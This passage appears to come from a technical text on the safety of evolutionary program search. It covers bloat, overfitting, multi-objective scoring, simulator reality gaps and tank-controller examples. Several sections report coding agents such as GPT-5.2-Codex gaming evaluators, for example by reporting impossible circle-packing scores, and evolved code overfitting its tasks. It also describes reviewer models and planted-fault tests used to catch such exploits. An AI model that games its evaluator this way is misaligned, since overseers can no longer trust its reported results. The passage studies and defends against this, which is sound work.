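A hard constraint gives the search little guidance. If every program in the first generation overflows, all of them are invalid and selection has no basis for preferring one to another. The designer can fix this by ranking invalid programs by how far they exceed the limit. Valid programs are also all equally acceptable, whether the level peaks at 1.6 m or 1.99 m, so it is sensible to set the simulated limit lower, perhaps at 1.8 m, to leave a margin. Yu and colleagues attribute a disappointing result to this kind of failure to distinguish between programs.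 With a hard threshold on security, evolution raised the share of secure programs only from 56.7% to 60.0%, a gain of one task in thirty.

Worst-case scoring maintains selection pressure. Each program's score is its error in its worst trial, so controller A scores 0.05 m, controller B scores 0.8 m, and A wins. However, one very hard trial can hide differences in the others. Suppose a trial starts at 1.99 m with full inflow throughout. Even with the valve fully open, the level falls by only 0.02 m per step, so no controller can achieve an average error below 0.28 m over twenty steps. Every controller that opens the valve fully in this trial and has no larger error in any other trial gets the same score, so a precise controller can tie with a sloppy one. One solution is to use the worst case to reject programs and the average to rank the rest.

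Neither remedy works unless the disaster happens during a trial. If controller B overflows in 1% of situations and the evaluator draws 20 situations at random, the chance of seeing no overflow is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With 300 situations it is still 5%, so in a population with a hundred such controllers, about five would show no overflow. To find rare failures faster than random draws do, the designer can include trials that start near the tank's limit with the inflow at its maximum.

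### Several objectives

The search can also keep several scores instead of combining them. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Selection discards dominated programs and keeps the rest, which form the Pareto front. If the objectives are average error and number of overflows, controllers A and B both survive, because B has a lower average error and A has fewer overflows. This makes the trade-off visible, but somebody still has to decide that no gain in precision is worth an overflow.

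The method also becomes less selective as the number of objectives grows. If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random programs dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, where m is the number of objectives. This chance is 1 in 2 for two objectives but 1 in 512 for ten, so with ten objectives, selection discards hardly any programs.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by running several linked searches, each with its own weights, and judging every candidate by its largest weighted shortfall:

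g = max over j of λⱼ(zⱼ − fⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the candidate's result on objective j, zⱼ is the best result any candidate has achieved on it, and λⱼ is the weight. A lower g is better. Suppose the best results so far are 80% for working code and 90% for secure code, and both weights are ½. A candidate with 80% and 60% has shortfalls of 0 and 30 points, so its g is 15. A candidate with 68% and 70% has shortfalls of 12 and 20 points, so its g is 10. The second candidate wins, although its average is slightly lower.

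With this rule, the full system produced secure code on 93.3% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure on 76.7%. With a weighted sum of the two objectives, the figures were 73.3% and 70.0%. The difference in working and secure code is two tasks out of thirty, and the same tasks were used for selection, so it is weak evidence that the rule is better.

Good results on two objectives may also come from different trials. When Yu and colleagues selected for security alone, 70.0% of the programs worked and 66.7% were secure, but only 46.7% were both, the same as before evolution. If the two pass rates are f and s, the combined rate can be anywhere from f + s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of the two, which here is 36.7% to 66.7%. The evaluator should therefore record how often a program meets both requirements in the same trial.

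### Held-out scores

A held-out test exposes programs that fit the fitness cases too closely. Yu and colleagues set aside some tasks that resembled those used in evolution and others that involved unfamiliar kinds of crash. They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same problem, with the two objectives merged into one score. Its security score rose by 20 points on the evolution tasks but did not improve on the unfamiliar ones, because the evolved code was too specific to the tasks it had evolved on. One agent, for example, assumed that every bug was the same memory error in the same branch of a text decoder. This was right often enough during evolution for the search to keep it, but it didn't help on other tasks. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the evolution tasks and 20.0 on the unfamiliar ones.

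Held-out cases help only if they differ from the fitness cases in a relevant way. New inflow patterns would not reveal the flaw in parent B if every trial still ended at step twenty. Held-out cases also won't reveal wear on the valve if the score doesn't measure it.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. Each time a designer sees a poor held-out result, changes the fitness function and runs the search again, that result has influenced selection. Kramár and colleagues recommend a workflow that uses held-out measures this way. This is a good use for them, but the final figure then has to come from data that played no part in the debugging.

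### Human and machine reviewers

In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function by picking the parents from candidates the computer displays. Anyone who saw a chart of the tank under parent B would notice the level rising at every step, without needing a rule about it. Lehman thinks interactive evolution could help with nearly all the safety problems of evolutionary search, since many of them come from using human judgement only in the initial setup.

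The main obstacle is fatigue. Looking at 25,000 charts for five seconds each would take almost 35 hours, and the person would lose focus long before the end. Lehman mentions that the work could be shared among many people or reduced by training a model to predict their choices. But the model then serves as the fitness function, and the search can exploit its errors. People also make errors, so a cleaning robot that they judge by a quick glance at the room may hide the mess under a rug.

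Looking only at the best program of each generation is more practical, since it means fifty charts instead of 25,000. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study similarly judged their runs mostly from graphs of the score and pictures of the solutions, because the programs could be more than a thousand lines long.

A language model can review every candidate, however many there are. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (May 2026), uses the separate reviewing agent described earlier to keep suspect programs from becoming parents. The test problem was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634, but without the reviewer, runs with GPT-5.2-Codex reported scores above ten billion.

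Simple geometry is enough to reject such scores. The circles cannot cover more area than the square, so πΣr² ≤ 1, which means Σr can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. In the runs without a reviewer, the researchers removed all scores above 3 before comparing results. That cutoff would have missed an exploit that scored 2.7, which would have passed as a large improvement on the record.

The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the candidates that GPT-5.2-Codex wrote, and 16.6% when the coding agents could also consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none from a smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The smaller model's unreviewed runs contained no impossible scores either, so it probably exploited the evaluator less. But two models, one problem and two runs per configuration are too few to establish that more capable models generally produce more exploits.

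The reviewer's benefit to the search is less clear. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the best valid scores were 2.63599 and 2.63110 with the reviewer, and 2.63599 in both configurations without it. Reviewing also used tokens, and the reviewed runs produced about a quarter fewer candidates on the same budget. On this problem, deleting impossible scores afterwards worked at least as well.

The study does not report how often the reviewer was wrong. Even a reviewer that catches nine exploits in ten would miss about ten in a run that produces 100. Those ten can still become parents, and their high scores will help them spread, as the variants that passed the test did in Avida.

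Designers can measure a reviewer's error rate by planting exploits. Yu and colleagues describe such a test for a language model that screens changes for overfitting, meaning changes that suit only the evolution tasks. They copy real candidates and plant one fault in each copy. They also include sound changes that look suspicious, such as a general-purpose tool named after the benchmark. The screening model receives the change and a short diagnosis, but not the detailed record of failures, because almost any change looks justified next to a real failure that it addresses. Yu and colleagues give no detection rates and note that planted faults can represent only the tricks that somebody thought of.

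### Why patching exploits is not enough

Most designers deal with exploits as they appear. In Lehman's description, the experimenter gets a surprising result, changes the fitness function to prevent it, and may then face a different exploit.

Suppose the tank's designer discovers that parent B, 0.8 × q, floods the room after 125 steps, and so extends the test from 20 steps to 200. Parent B now fails. But the program 0.8325 × q lets the level rise by only 0.1 mm per step at full inflow, so its average error over 200 steps is 0.010 m. The safe child, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5), settles at about 1.53 m and has an average error of 0.032 m. Selection therefore favours 0.8325 × q, which will flood the room after 5,000 steps. The designer could extend the test to 5,000 steps, but 0.8333 × q would pass and flood the room after 125,000.

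These programs all ignore the level, and a single new trial exposes this flaw. If the tank starts at 1.9 m with full inflow, 0.8325 × q barely changes the level and averages an error of 0.40 m over twenty steps, while the child lowers the level and averages 0.21 m. Adding this trial is far better than lengthening the test because it addresses the cause, but the designer has to understand the cause first, and programs with other flaws may still pass.

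A run without exploits is also weak evidence that the fitness function is sound. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a particular exploit. A run of 25,000 candidates will miss it 78% of the time, but a run ten times as long will miss it only 8% of the time. A fitness function that seemed sound in a small experiment can therefore fail in a larger search. Using a language model that makes larger edits may also raise the chance per candidate.

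The grammar described earlier, which forces the valve fully open above 1.8 m, does not have this weakness. Its guarantee follows from the tank's equation and covers every program the grammar allows, so it holds in the simulated tank even if the fitness function is badly wrong.

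## Keeping program size under control

The safe tank controller, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5), has seven nodes. Crossover can easily turn it into a much larger program that does the same thing. For example, adding (q − q) × S makes no difference, whatever number the subtree S computes, because q − q is always zero. If S has 88 nodes, the full tree now has 100, and an engineer could delete 93 of them without changing how the valve moves.

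GP populations collect a lot of code like this. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that average program size in a run often stayed the same for some generations and then grew quickly, usually with no matching rise in fitness. This is bloat, which Poli and colleagues distinguish from useful growth. The safe controller is an example of useful growth because it is larger than its parents, which had five and three nodes, but also scores better than both.

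### Why programs grow

An equation for the average program size narrows down the possible causes:

E[μ(t + 1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t + 1) is the average size in the next generation, E marks an expected value, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability of selecting a program of size ℓ from the current generation. The sum runs over all sizes. Suppose half the programs have 5 nodes and half have 15, so the average is 10. If 60% of the selected parents have 15 nodes, the expected average in the next generation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11.

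Crossover does not appear in the equation because the piece it removes and the piece it inserts are the same size on average, as long as it chooses both in the same way. Average program size can therefore keep rising only if selection picks large programs more often than chance would. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why selection would favor large programs when the extra code doesn't improve their score.

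One explanation for program growth is replication accuracy. A program spreads only if its children work as well as it does, and padding makes that more likely. In the 100-node controller, 88% of the possible crossover points lie inside S, where a change has no effect. In the seven-node version, almost any crossover alters the valve's behaviour, usually for the worse. Both programs get the same score, but more of the padded program's children work as well as their parent.

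Removal bias arises because ineffective code tends to sit low in the tree, in subtrees that are smaller than average. When crossover removes one of these subtrees, the child keeps its parent's fitness, and the replacement is larger on average. Removing a large subtree is more likely to take effective code with it and ruin the child. Children that survive selection therefore tend to be bigger than their parents.

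There are also far more long programs than short ones. With three functions and three kinds of leaf (h, q and a constant), the tank's language has 27 trees of three nodes, 486 of five and 10,935 of seven. Above a certain size, the distribution of fitness hardly changes with length, so most programs with any given fitness are long. A search that moves among equally good programs will therefore drift towards the long ones.

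The most recent explanation for program growth is crossover bias. Crossover doesn't change the average program size, but it varies the sizes and creates many tiny programs. With two seven-node parents, it picks the root of the first tree one time in seven and a leaf of the second four times in seven, so about 8% of the children are a single leaf. In the tank example, a program consisting only of the leaf h holds the valve fully open whenever the level is above 1 m. Programs this small are almost always useless, so selection discards them, which raises the average size of those that remain. Crossover then creates more tiny programs, and the cycle repeats.

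All four explanations may be partly right, and Poli and colleagues report that no single theory accounts for all the experimental results. They also describe simplified simulations that record only each program's fitness and its amounts of active and inactive code. Programs in these simulations still grow much as they do in real runs, so bloat doesn't seem to depend on the details of any one language.

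### Langdon's long runs

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let bloat continue far longer than anyone had before. The task was the six-input multiplexer, a logic circuit in which two inputs select which of the other four to pass on. The programs were trees of AND, OR, NAND and NOR. Langdon scored each tree by how many of the 64 input combinations it answered correctly. Each parent won a tournament of seven, and crossover produced all the children, without mutation.

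The main runs had a population of 500 and were set to stop after 10,000 generations or when a tree reached a million nodes. The first run hit the size limit after 5,355 generations. All 500 trees had reached the perfect score of 64 by generation 312, so no later change could improve a program, but the trees kept growing.

This is because about two-thirds of the later generations still contained at least one child that crossover had broken. Tournament selection removed these children immediately. Langdon examined 6,695 of them and found that in 90% of cases the parent that supplied the root of the tree was smaller than average. The children were similar in size to that parent, so removing them raised the average size slightly, and these increases accumulated over thousands of generations. This is roughly what the replication accuracy theory predicts.

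Very little of the code affected the output. A typical tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 had any effect. One from generation 500 had 16,831, of which 141 had an effect, and its working part looked much the same as the earlier tree's. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the effective code in the whole population came from the same 721 positions near the root. Effective code averaged 497 nodes over the run.

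Subtrees with a constant output protected this core. If one input of an AND is always 0, the output is always 0, whatever the other input is. Such constants arise easily in deep trees, because each function passes on less information than it receives. Over 500 generations, 99.6% of the children had changes only in code beneath a constant. Fewer than 0.4% of these lost the perfect score, compared with about 40% of the children in which crossover changed code elsewhere.

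Langdon also made ten runs of 100,000 generations with no size limit, using a population of only 50 to keep the amount of computation manageable. Two of the runs solved the problem. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but the trees did not grow forever. At the end of each run, the average size was between 0.01% and 6% of that run's maximum.

Langdon attributes the shrinkage to selection no longer working on very large trees. If the core has c nodes and the tree has s, a random crossover hits the core with probability c/s. In a population of N, this happens about N × c/s times per generation. Once s exceeds N × c, most generations contain no broken children, so every program has the same score and size drifts up and down at random. For the main runs, this gives a limit of about 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes. For the small populations, Langdon expected about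 25,000, but the median of the average size was 42,507. The prediction is therefore rough, and the limit is too high to be useful to an engineer.

### What the extra code costs

Slowness is a safety problem in a controller. A small processor that evaluates a million nodes per second and has to set the valve every 10 milliseconds can run a tree of at most 10,000 nodes. Langdon's tree from generation 400 would take 15.5 milliseconds and miss every deadline, although its 111 effective nodes need only about a tenth of a millisecond. At four bytes per node, the tree would also need 62 kB of memory, too much for a chip with 32 kB. Neither problem will appear on the desktop computer that runs the search, so the evaluator should count nodes, or somebody should time the program on the processor that will run it.

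Large programs are also hard to check. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each node could read the 111 effective nodes in about nine minutes, but would need more than 21 hours for the whole tree. Proofs about a program also usually take more work as the program grows.

Code that had no effect in Langdon's tests doesn't need review, because Langdon tested all 64 possible inputs to the multiplexer. Most controllers have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so code that had no effect in testing might still have one in use.

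### Code that the tests never use

Code is ineffective only with respect to the fitness cases. Suppose that in every test of the tank, the inflow was either zero or at its maximum, so q was always 0 or 1. Then q × (1 − q) was always zero, just like q − q, and the search might return

(0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5) + q × (1 − q) × S

In the tests, this program behaves exactly like the safe controller and gets the same score. S is ineffective, so selection has no influence on what it contains, and crossover can put anything there.

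If S is −4, the program is dangerous. At half inflow, q × (1 − q) is 0.25, so the last term is −1 and the program computes h − 2.1. The valve therefore stays shut until the level passes 2.1 m. Starting from 1.5 m, the water rises by 5 cm per step and reaches the limit in ten steps. Any constant S below about −1.9 would eventually cause an overflow at half inflow.

The padding in a bloated controller may be harmless, like (q − q) × S, or it may be thousands of untested nodes that change the controller's output in a situation the designer left out of the tests. The score is the same either way. The second case is more likely if the language has an "if" function, because one branch may never run during the tests.

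Testing every input is sometimes feasible. If the tank's two sensors each give one of 4,096 readings, there are about 16.8 million pairs. The controller has no memory, so its output depends only on the current pair, and a computer that evaluates a million pairs per second could check them all in 17 seconds. With four such sensors, the same check would take about nine years.

### Size and overfitting

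A program with more code can also fit the fitness cases more closely than it should. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, proved a limit on how much worse such a program can do on new data. They studied symbolic regression, in which GP looks for a formula that predicts a number. If the m fitness cases are a random sample of the situations the program will face, then with probability at least 1 − δ every program the search could return satisfies

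true error ≤ error on the fitness cases + C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(log T / m) + C₃√(log(1/δ) / m)

The error is on a scale from 0 to 1, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers. The first square root accounts for fitting the constants, where s is the maximum number of nodes, R is the limit on how large the constants can be, and G is how strongly the output can react to a change in them. The second accounts for choosing a structure, where T is the number of structures within the size and depth limits and B is the largest possible output.

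The logarithm of T grows roughly in proportion to s, so both penalties rise with √(s/m). Quadrupling the size limit doubles them, unless the designer also supplies four times as many fitness cases. Depth matters much less. For functions with one or two inputs, each extra node multiplies the bound on T by a factor that includes 4cos²(π/(D + 2)), where D is the maximum depth. This term is 3.73 for a depth of 10 and 3.92 for a depth of 20. In the tank's language, halving the depth limit from 20 to 10 reduces the penalty for structure by less than 1%, while halving the size limit reduces it by about 29%.

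Suppose the tank's programs are to imitate the valve settings of a skilled operator. The settings lie between 0 and 1, so B is 1. If C₂ were also 1, a search limited to 99 nodes and a depth of 10 would need about 35,000 recorded settings to reduce the bound's structure term to 0.1. With a limit of 21 nodes, it would need about 7,400. Nomura and colleagues say that their bound assumes the worst case and may be much too pessimistic, so it is better evidence that smaller programs need fewer cases than of how many cases a designer needs.

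The bound also depends on the size limit, regardless of the size of the program the search selects. A three-node program from a search that allowed 10,000 nodes gets no better guarantee than a 10,000-node one, because a search with more programs to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the cases by luck.

Experiments show that bloat and overfitting can occur separately. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva measured the two independently in *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming* (2010), and argued that eliminating one does not necessarily eliminate the other. Part of their evidence came from operator equalisation, which controls how many programs of each length a population contains. It nearly eliminated bloat, but the small programs could still overfit.

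Keeping programs small makes them faster and easier to check, but a small program still needs a held-out test, as the tank example shows. Adding (q − q) × S to a program bloats it but doesn't change its output for any input, so the longer program can't do any worse on new cases. The program 0.8325 × q, which did so well in the 200-step test, has only three nodes.

### Limits and penalties

The simplest remedy is a limit on the number of nodes or the depth of the tree. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50 to 200%. For a seven-node tank controller, this gives a limit of 11 to 21 nodes. The estimate may be wrong, so setting the limit usually takes some trial and error.

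Many systems mistakenly apply the size limit in a way that favors large programs. When crossover produces a child that is too large, they copy one parent into the next generation instead. If half the children of a 20-node parent would exceed the limit, half of its crossovers return an exact copy of it, while a seven-node parent is replaced by whatever crossover produces. The population then fills up with programs just under the limit. Any other rule that rejects children can go wrong in the same way.

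One good alternative is to try again with new crossover points or new parents. Another is to accept the oversized child but give it the worst possible score (on the tank, a very large error), so that selection removes it in the next round.

Limits also affect the shape of the trees. A depth limit tends to produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while a size limit tends to produce long, stringy ones.

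Another approach is to change crossover. Size-fair crossover picks a random piece of the first parent, counts its nodes, and chooses a piece of the second parent that is not much bigger. This directly counters removal bias. Some mutations always shrink the program. Hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a smaller piece of itself, and shrink mutation replaces it with a single leaf.

Parsimony pressure, the most common remedy, subtracts a size penalty from each program's fitness, so selection uses f − cℓ for a program of size ℓ and fitness f. Choosing c is difficult because programs still bloat if it is too small, and the search finds tiny programs that don't do the task if it is too large.

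In the tank example, too large a size penalty would favour Parent B (0.8 × q), which floods the room, over the safe controller. Each program's score is its error plus a penalty of c metres per node, and lower scores are better. Parent B has three nodes and an error of 0.042 m, and the safe controller has seven nodes and an error of 0.022 m. Parent B scores better if 0.042 + 3c is less than 0.022 + 7c, which is true for any penalty above 0.005 m (5 mm) per node.

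Covariant parsimony pressure calculates c afresh in every generation from the population itself:

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

The covariance measures how much size and fitness rise together, and the variance measures how spread out the sizes are. For example, four programs might have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses 5, 6, 8 and 9, where higher fitness is better. Their average size is 25 and their average fitness is 7. The covariance is (30 + 5 + 5 + 30)/4 = 17.5 and the variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225)/4 = 125, so c = 17.5/125 = 0.14.

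| Size | Fitness | Penalty | Adjusted fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Size and adjusted fitness are now uncorrelated. The 30-node program comes first because it performs better than expected for its size, and the 10-node program comes second.

If selection picks each program with a probability proportional to its original fitness, the size equation gives an expected parent size of 27.5 nodes, so average program size grows. With the adjusted fitness, the expected parent size is exactly 25, the current average. The balance is less exact with tournament selection, which uses only the fitness ranking. Poli and colleagues show 500-generation runs on the six-input multiplexer in which the method kept the average size close to its starting value, with some drift. A variant lets the user set a target size for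 each generation. With either version, users should judge whether a run has found a solution by the original fitness, because the adjusted fitness changes with the population.

A gentler rule, called lexicographic parsimony pressure, uses size only to break ties. Under this rule, parent B could never beat the safe controller, because their scores differ. But the seven-node controller would beat the padded version with 100 nodes, because their scores are exactly the same. However, a lot of extra code can survive if it improves the score even slightly.

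The Tarpeian method is cruder. It picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random and gives them the worst score without running them. This eliminates some good programs, but it makes the run faster and reduces the number of programs the computer executes that no one has read. The designer can adjust the pressure against long programs by changing how often they are given the worst score.

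Operator equalisation sorts child programs into bins by length and accepts a child only if its bin has room. This prevents the buildup of tiny programs that, according to the crossover bias theory, causes bloat. Later versions adjust the bins during the run, giving more room to lengths whose programs have scored well. The system has to create and reject many children, which takes time.

### Deleting code safely

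An engineer can also simplify programs during the search or after it. One way is to use algebra to find and delete code that never matters, such as q − q. Another is to have a tool run the program on the fitness cases, find the subtrees that give the same value on every case, and replace each with that value.

The second way is more powerful because it finds constants that are hard to recognise by algebra, but it relies entirely on the tests. In the program with q × (1 − q) × S, it would replace the last term with zero and remove the danger by luck. It could just as easily remove a safeguard, such as the emergency branch that the grammar forces into every tank program to open the valve fully above 1.8 m. If the level never passes 1.8 m in any fitness case, that branch is ineffective code by definition, and the tool will delete it.

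Parsimony pressure carries the same risk. If the language makes the emergency branch optional, a program without it is shorter and scores the same, so any penalty on size will favour leaving it out. Before applying parsimony pressure, the designer should include tests that start close to the limit, or make the emergency branch a fixed part of the grammar that neither crossover nor the simplifier can change.

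Even algebraic simplification can change what a program does, because computers round numbers. On paper, (h + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷ equals h. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic it equals 0 at any level the tank can reach, because h is too small to change the rounded sum. A tool that simplifies the expression to h therefore changes the program's output. The simplified version is best treated as a new program that has to pass every test again, including the held-out ones. If the sensors have few enough possible readings, running both versions on all of them will show whether their outputs match.

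### When a language model writes the code

Language models don't swap random subtrees, so the classical explanations of bloat do not carry over directly. The programs they evolve still grow, but so far by much less than in classical genetic programming. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is based on EvoTrace, a dataset of the full records of 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four systems, five language models and 16 tasks. On mathematical tasks, the best program at the end was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.7 times as many numerical constants. On programming-contest problems, where the starting programs were already long, the typical length hardly changed.

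These figures come from short lineages. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, since most of the other edits were dead ends. Growing to 1.33 times the original length over six edits means growing about 5% per edit. At that rate, a program would be more than ten times its original length after 50 edits. Nobody knows whether growth would continue this way, so the small growth in EvoTrace is not strong evidence that LLM-driven evolution is free of bloat.

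The records also show that, in a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added had already appeared in an ancestor of the program and been removed, usually about five iterations earlier. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the same setting of 0.99992 disappeared and came back repeatedly. The share may overstate how much real code returned because, according to an appendix to the study, the measure also counts changes to comments and lines that differ only in their numbers. Re-adding lines doesn't make programs longer, but it wastes tokens, and a fault that someone has seen disappear may come back later in the run.

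On the mathematical tasks, stopping a run earlier may give a shorter program that scores as well. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical constants, using 24 evaluations for each program. The tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. They did not report how much shorter these programs were.

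For the contest problems, they also re-scored programs on the contest organisers' private tests. Of 30 combinations of system and problem, nine had improved on their starting program, nine had got worse and twelve had not changed. Three of the nine that got worse lost more than 200 rating points. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 points while another, which had also raised its public score, lost 1,610. Contest programs typically didn't grow, so bloat probably doesn't explain most of these failures, which look more like overfitting without bloat.

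Longer programs sometimes perform better than shorter ones. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked programs that language models evolved for three optimisation tasks. In one of the systems studied, the code grew steadily longer over the run. More complex programs tended to score better on two of the tasks, general numerical optimisation and packing items into bins. They tended to score worse on the third, the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A designer who penalises length from the start may therefore lose good programs on some tasks, and will need to compare runs with and without the penalty.

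A designer who uses a language model can ask it for short programs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-Meta-SR*, where they evolved selection rules for symbolic regression. Their prompt included a request for no more than 30 lines of code. When the system chose which programs to keep, it also marked down any that were longer than a similar rival but no better. In an otherwise identical setup, the best programs had 43 lines with these controls and 80 without them. With a newer model, they had 50 and 124. In both comparisons, the scores were the same with and without the controls.

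This is encouraging, though each figure is the median of only three runs, and the experiment did not test the prompt separately from the selection rule. The prompt alone was clearly not enough, because even with both controls the best programs were well over the 30 lines it specified. A designer who needs a firm limit, for example to fit the program on a small chip, should have software reject any program that exceeds it. The software should count nodes in the parsed code or bytes after compilation. A limit on lines is easy to get round, since Python allows several statements on one line, and a search that favours fewer lines may well produce programs written that way.

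## Scoring in simulation

Every score so far has come from a simulated tank that follows its equation exactly. A real tank would deviate from that equation because its valve might stick or its level sensor might lag, and a simulator that leaves this out will score some controllers too highly. The mismatch between the simulator and the real tank is called the reality gap.

Engineers score candidates in simulation because testing every one on a machine is slow and sometimes dangerous. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, mentions that evolving collision avoidance on a real small wheeled robot took 65 hours, at 39 minutes per generation. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, add that batteries run down, parts fail, and an early controller may damage the robot or injure a bystander.

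### Why selection makes simulator error worse

Simulator error inflates the winner's score, just as lucky starts did in the search for probe designs. Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 controllers that are all equally good in reality, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest error is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winner looks about 16 points better than it is. This overestimate grows as the search tests more controllers. It would be about 8 points with ten controllers and 22 with 100,000.

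Controllers usually do differ in quality, so simulator error also leads to choosing a worse one. If true quality and simulator error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer of 1,000 controllers scores about 23 points above average, but only half of that lead is real. If the error's standard deviation is 10 points, the top scorer scores 36 points above average but is only 7 points better than average. A perfect simulator would have found a controller 16 points better than average.

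Rerunning the simulation does not help, because the simulator makes the same error about the same controller each time. Evolution can also do worse than this calculation suggests, because further mutations can add to an inherited error.

On the tank, suppose the real sensor reports every level six steps late, while the simulator has no delay. The search finds the program

8.33 × (0.1 × q + h − 1.5)

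which opens the valve just far enough to bring the level to 1.5 m in a single step, if the valve can do so. In one trial, the tank stands at 1.4 m with no inflow, and then the inflow jumps to its maximum. The simulated level reaches 1.5 m one step later and stays there, so the average error over twenty steps is practically zero. The safe controller from earlier, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5), takes eleven steps to get there and averages 0.025 m.

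On the real tank, the sensor keeps reporting 1.4 m, so the fast program holds the valve shut for seven steps while the level rises 0.1 m per step. The water reaches 2.1 m and overflows. The safe controller gets the same late readings but reacts gently, and the level peaks at about 1.57 m. Selection in this simulator would still pick the fast program every time.

### How much noise to add

An old remedy is to add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors, so that a controller cannot depend on exact values. Sofge and colleagues describe early experiments by Grefenstette and others, who concluded that too much noise was better than too little because it encouraged more general solutions.

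Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this on the Khepera, a round robot less than 6 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real sensors and motors behaved and built a simulator from the measurements. In the simulator they evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They did this with no noise, with the amount they had measured, and with twice that amount, using five runs for each combination of task and noise level. They then loaded the thirty networks onto the real robot and gave each network two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its simulated behaviour and one for how closely the real robot matched it.

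| Task | Noise | Quality in simulation | Match with real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | Measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount did best on both tasks. The size of the differences is uncertain because each row covers only five runs and the marks are the experimenters' own judgements. The individual failures are better evidence because they show how a controller can exploit either mistake.

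One controller that evolved in a simulation without noise circled the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. Its network ignored the sensors on one side, which did no harm as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off its circuit and hit things on its blind side.

A controller that evolved with double noise had the opposite problem. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the other side, and when the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received barely enough light to register. In the simulator, random noise often pushed both readings up at once, which drove the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. The controller scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how well that behaviour matched reality.

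Simulated noise also has to be correlated between sensors in the way that real noise is. Simulators commonly give each sensor its own independent noise, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality With Improved Models*, found groups of sensors whose errors rose and fell together. This matters for any controller that averages its sensors. If eight sensors each have independent noise of 10 units, their average has noise of about 3.5, but if their errors are identical, the average is as noisy as a single sensor. A controller that evolved with independent noise may therefore rely on the average being steadier than it is on the real robot. When Meeden modelled the correlation, controllers transferred better.

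### Minimal simulations

Jakobi later explained the jittering robot differently. He thought the problem was less the amount of extra noise than its presence in every trial, which let controllers rely on the noise just as they could rely on a wall.

He therefore proposed that designers model only the few features of the world that the task needs, which he called the base set, and model those roughly. Everything else in the simulator is there only because the software needs some value at that point. The simulator should change all of this at random from one trial to the next, so that only controllers that ignore it score well every time. It should also vary the base set slightly between trials, by about as much as the designer thinks the model is wrong, so that controllers have to tolerate its errors.

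Jakobi's main test was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera drove up a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction, so it needed to remember where the lamp had been. His simulator had about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It modelled only an endless straight corridor, not a maze. When the simulated robot had gone far enough, the program moved it into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall, so that everything in front of it looked like a T-junction.

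The simulation had a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others and random in others. He also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle, the length of the lit section, the pull of the wheels to one side and the range of the sensors. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials.

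A typical run took about four hours on a workstation of the time, and the same trials would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi then tested one of the resulting networks on a real Khepera robot in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it turned the right way in all sixty trials. The simulator had only used widths of 13 to 23 cm, so the network's success in the 11 cm corridor showed that it had some margin. Still, sixty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, which would be far too high for the controller of a tank that must never overflow.

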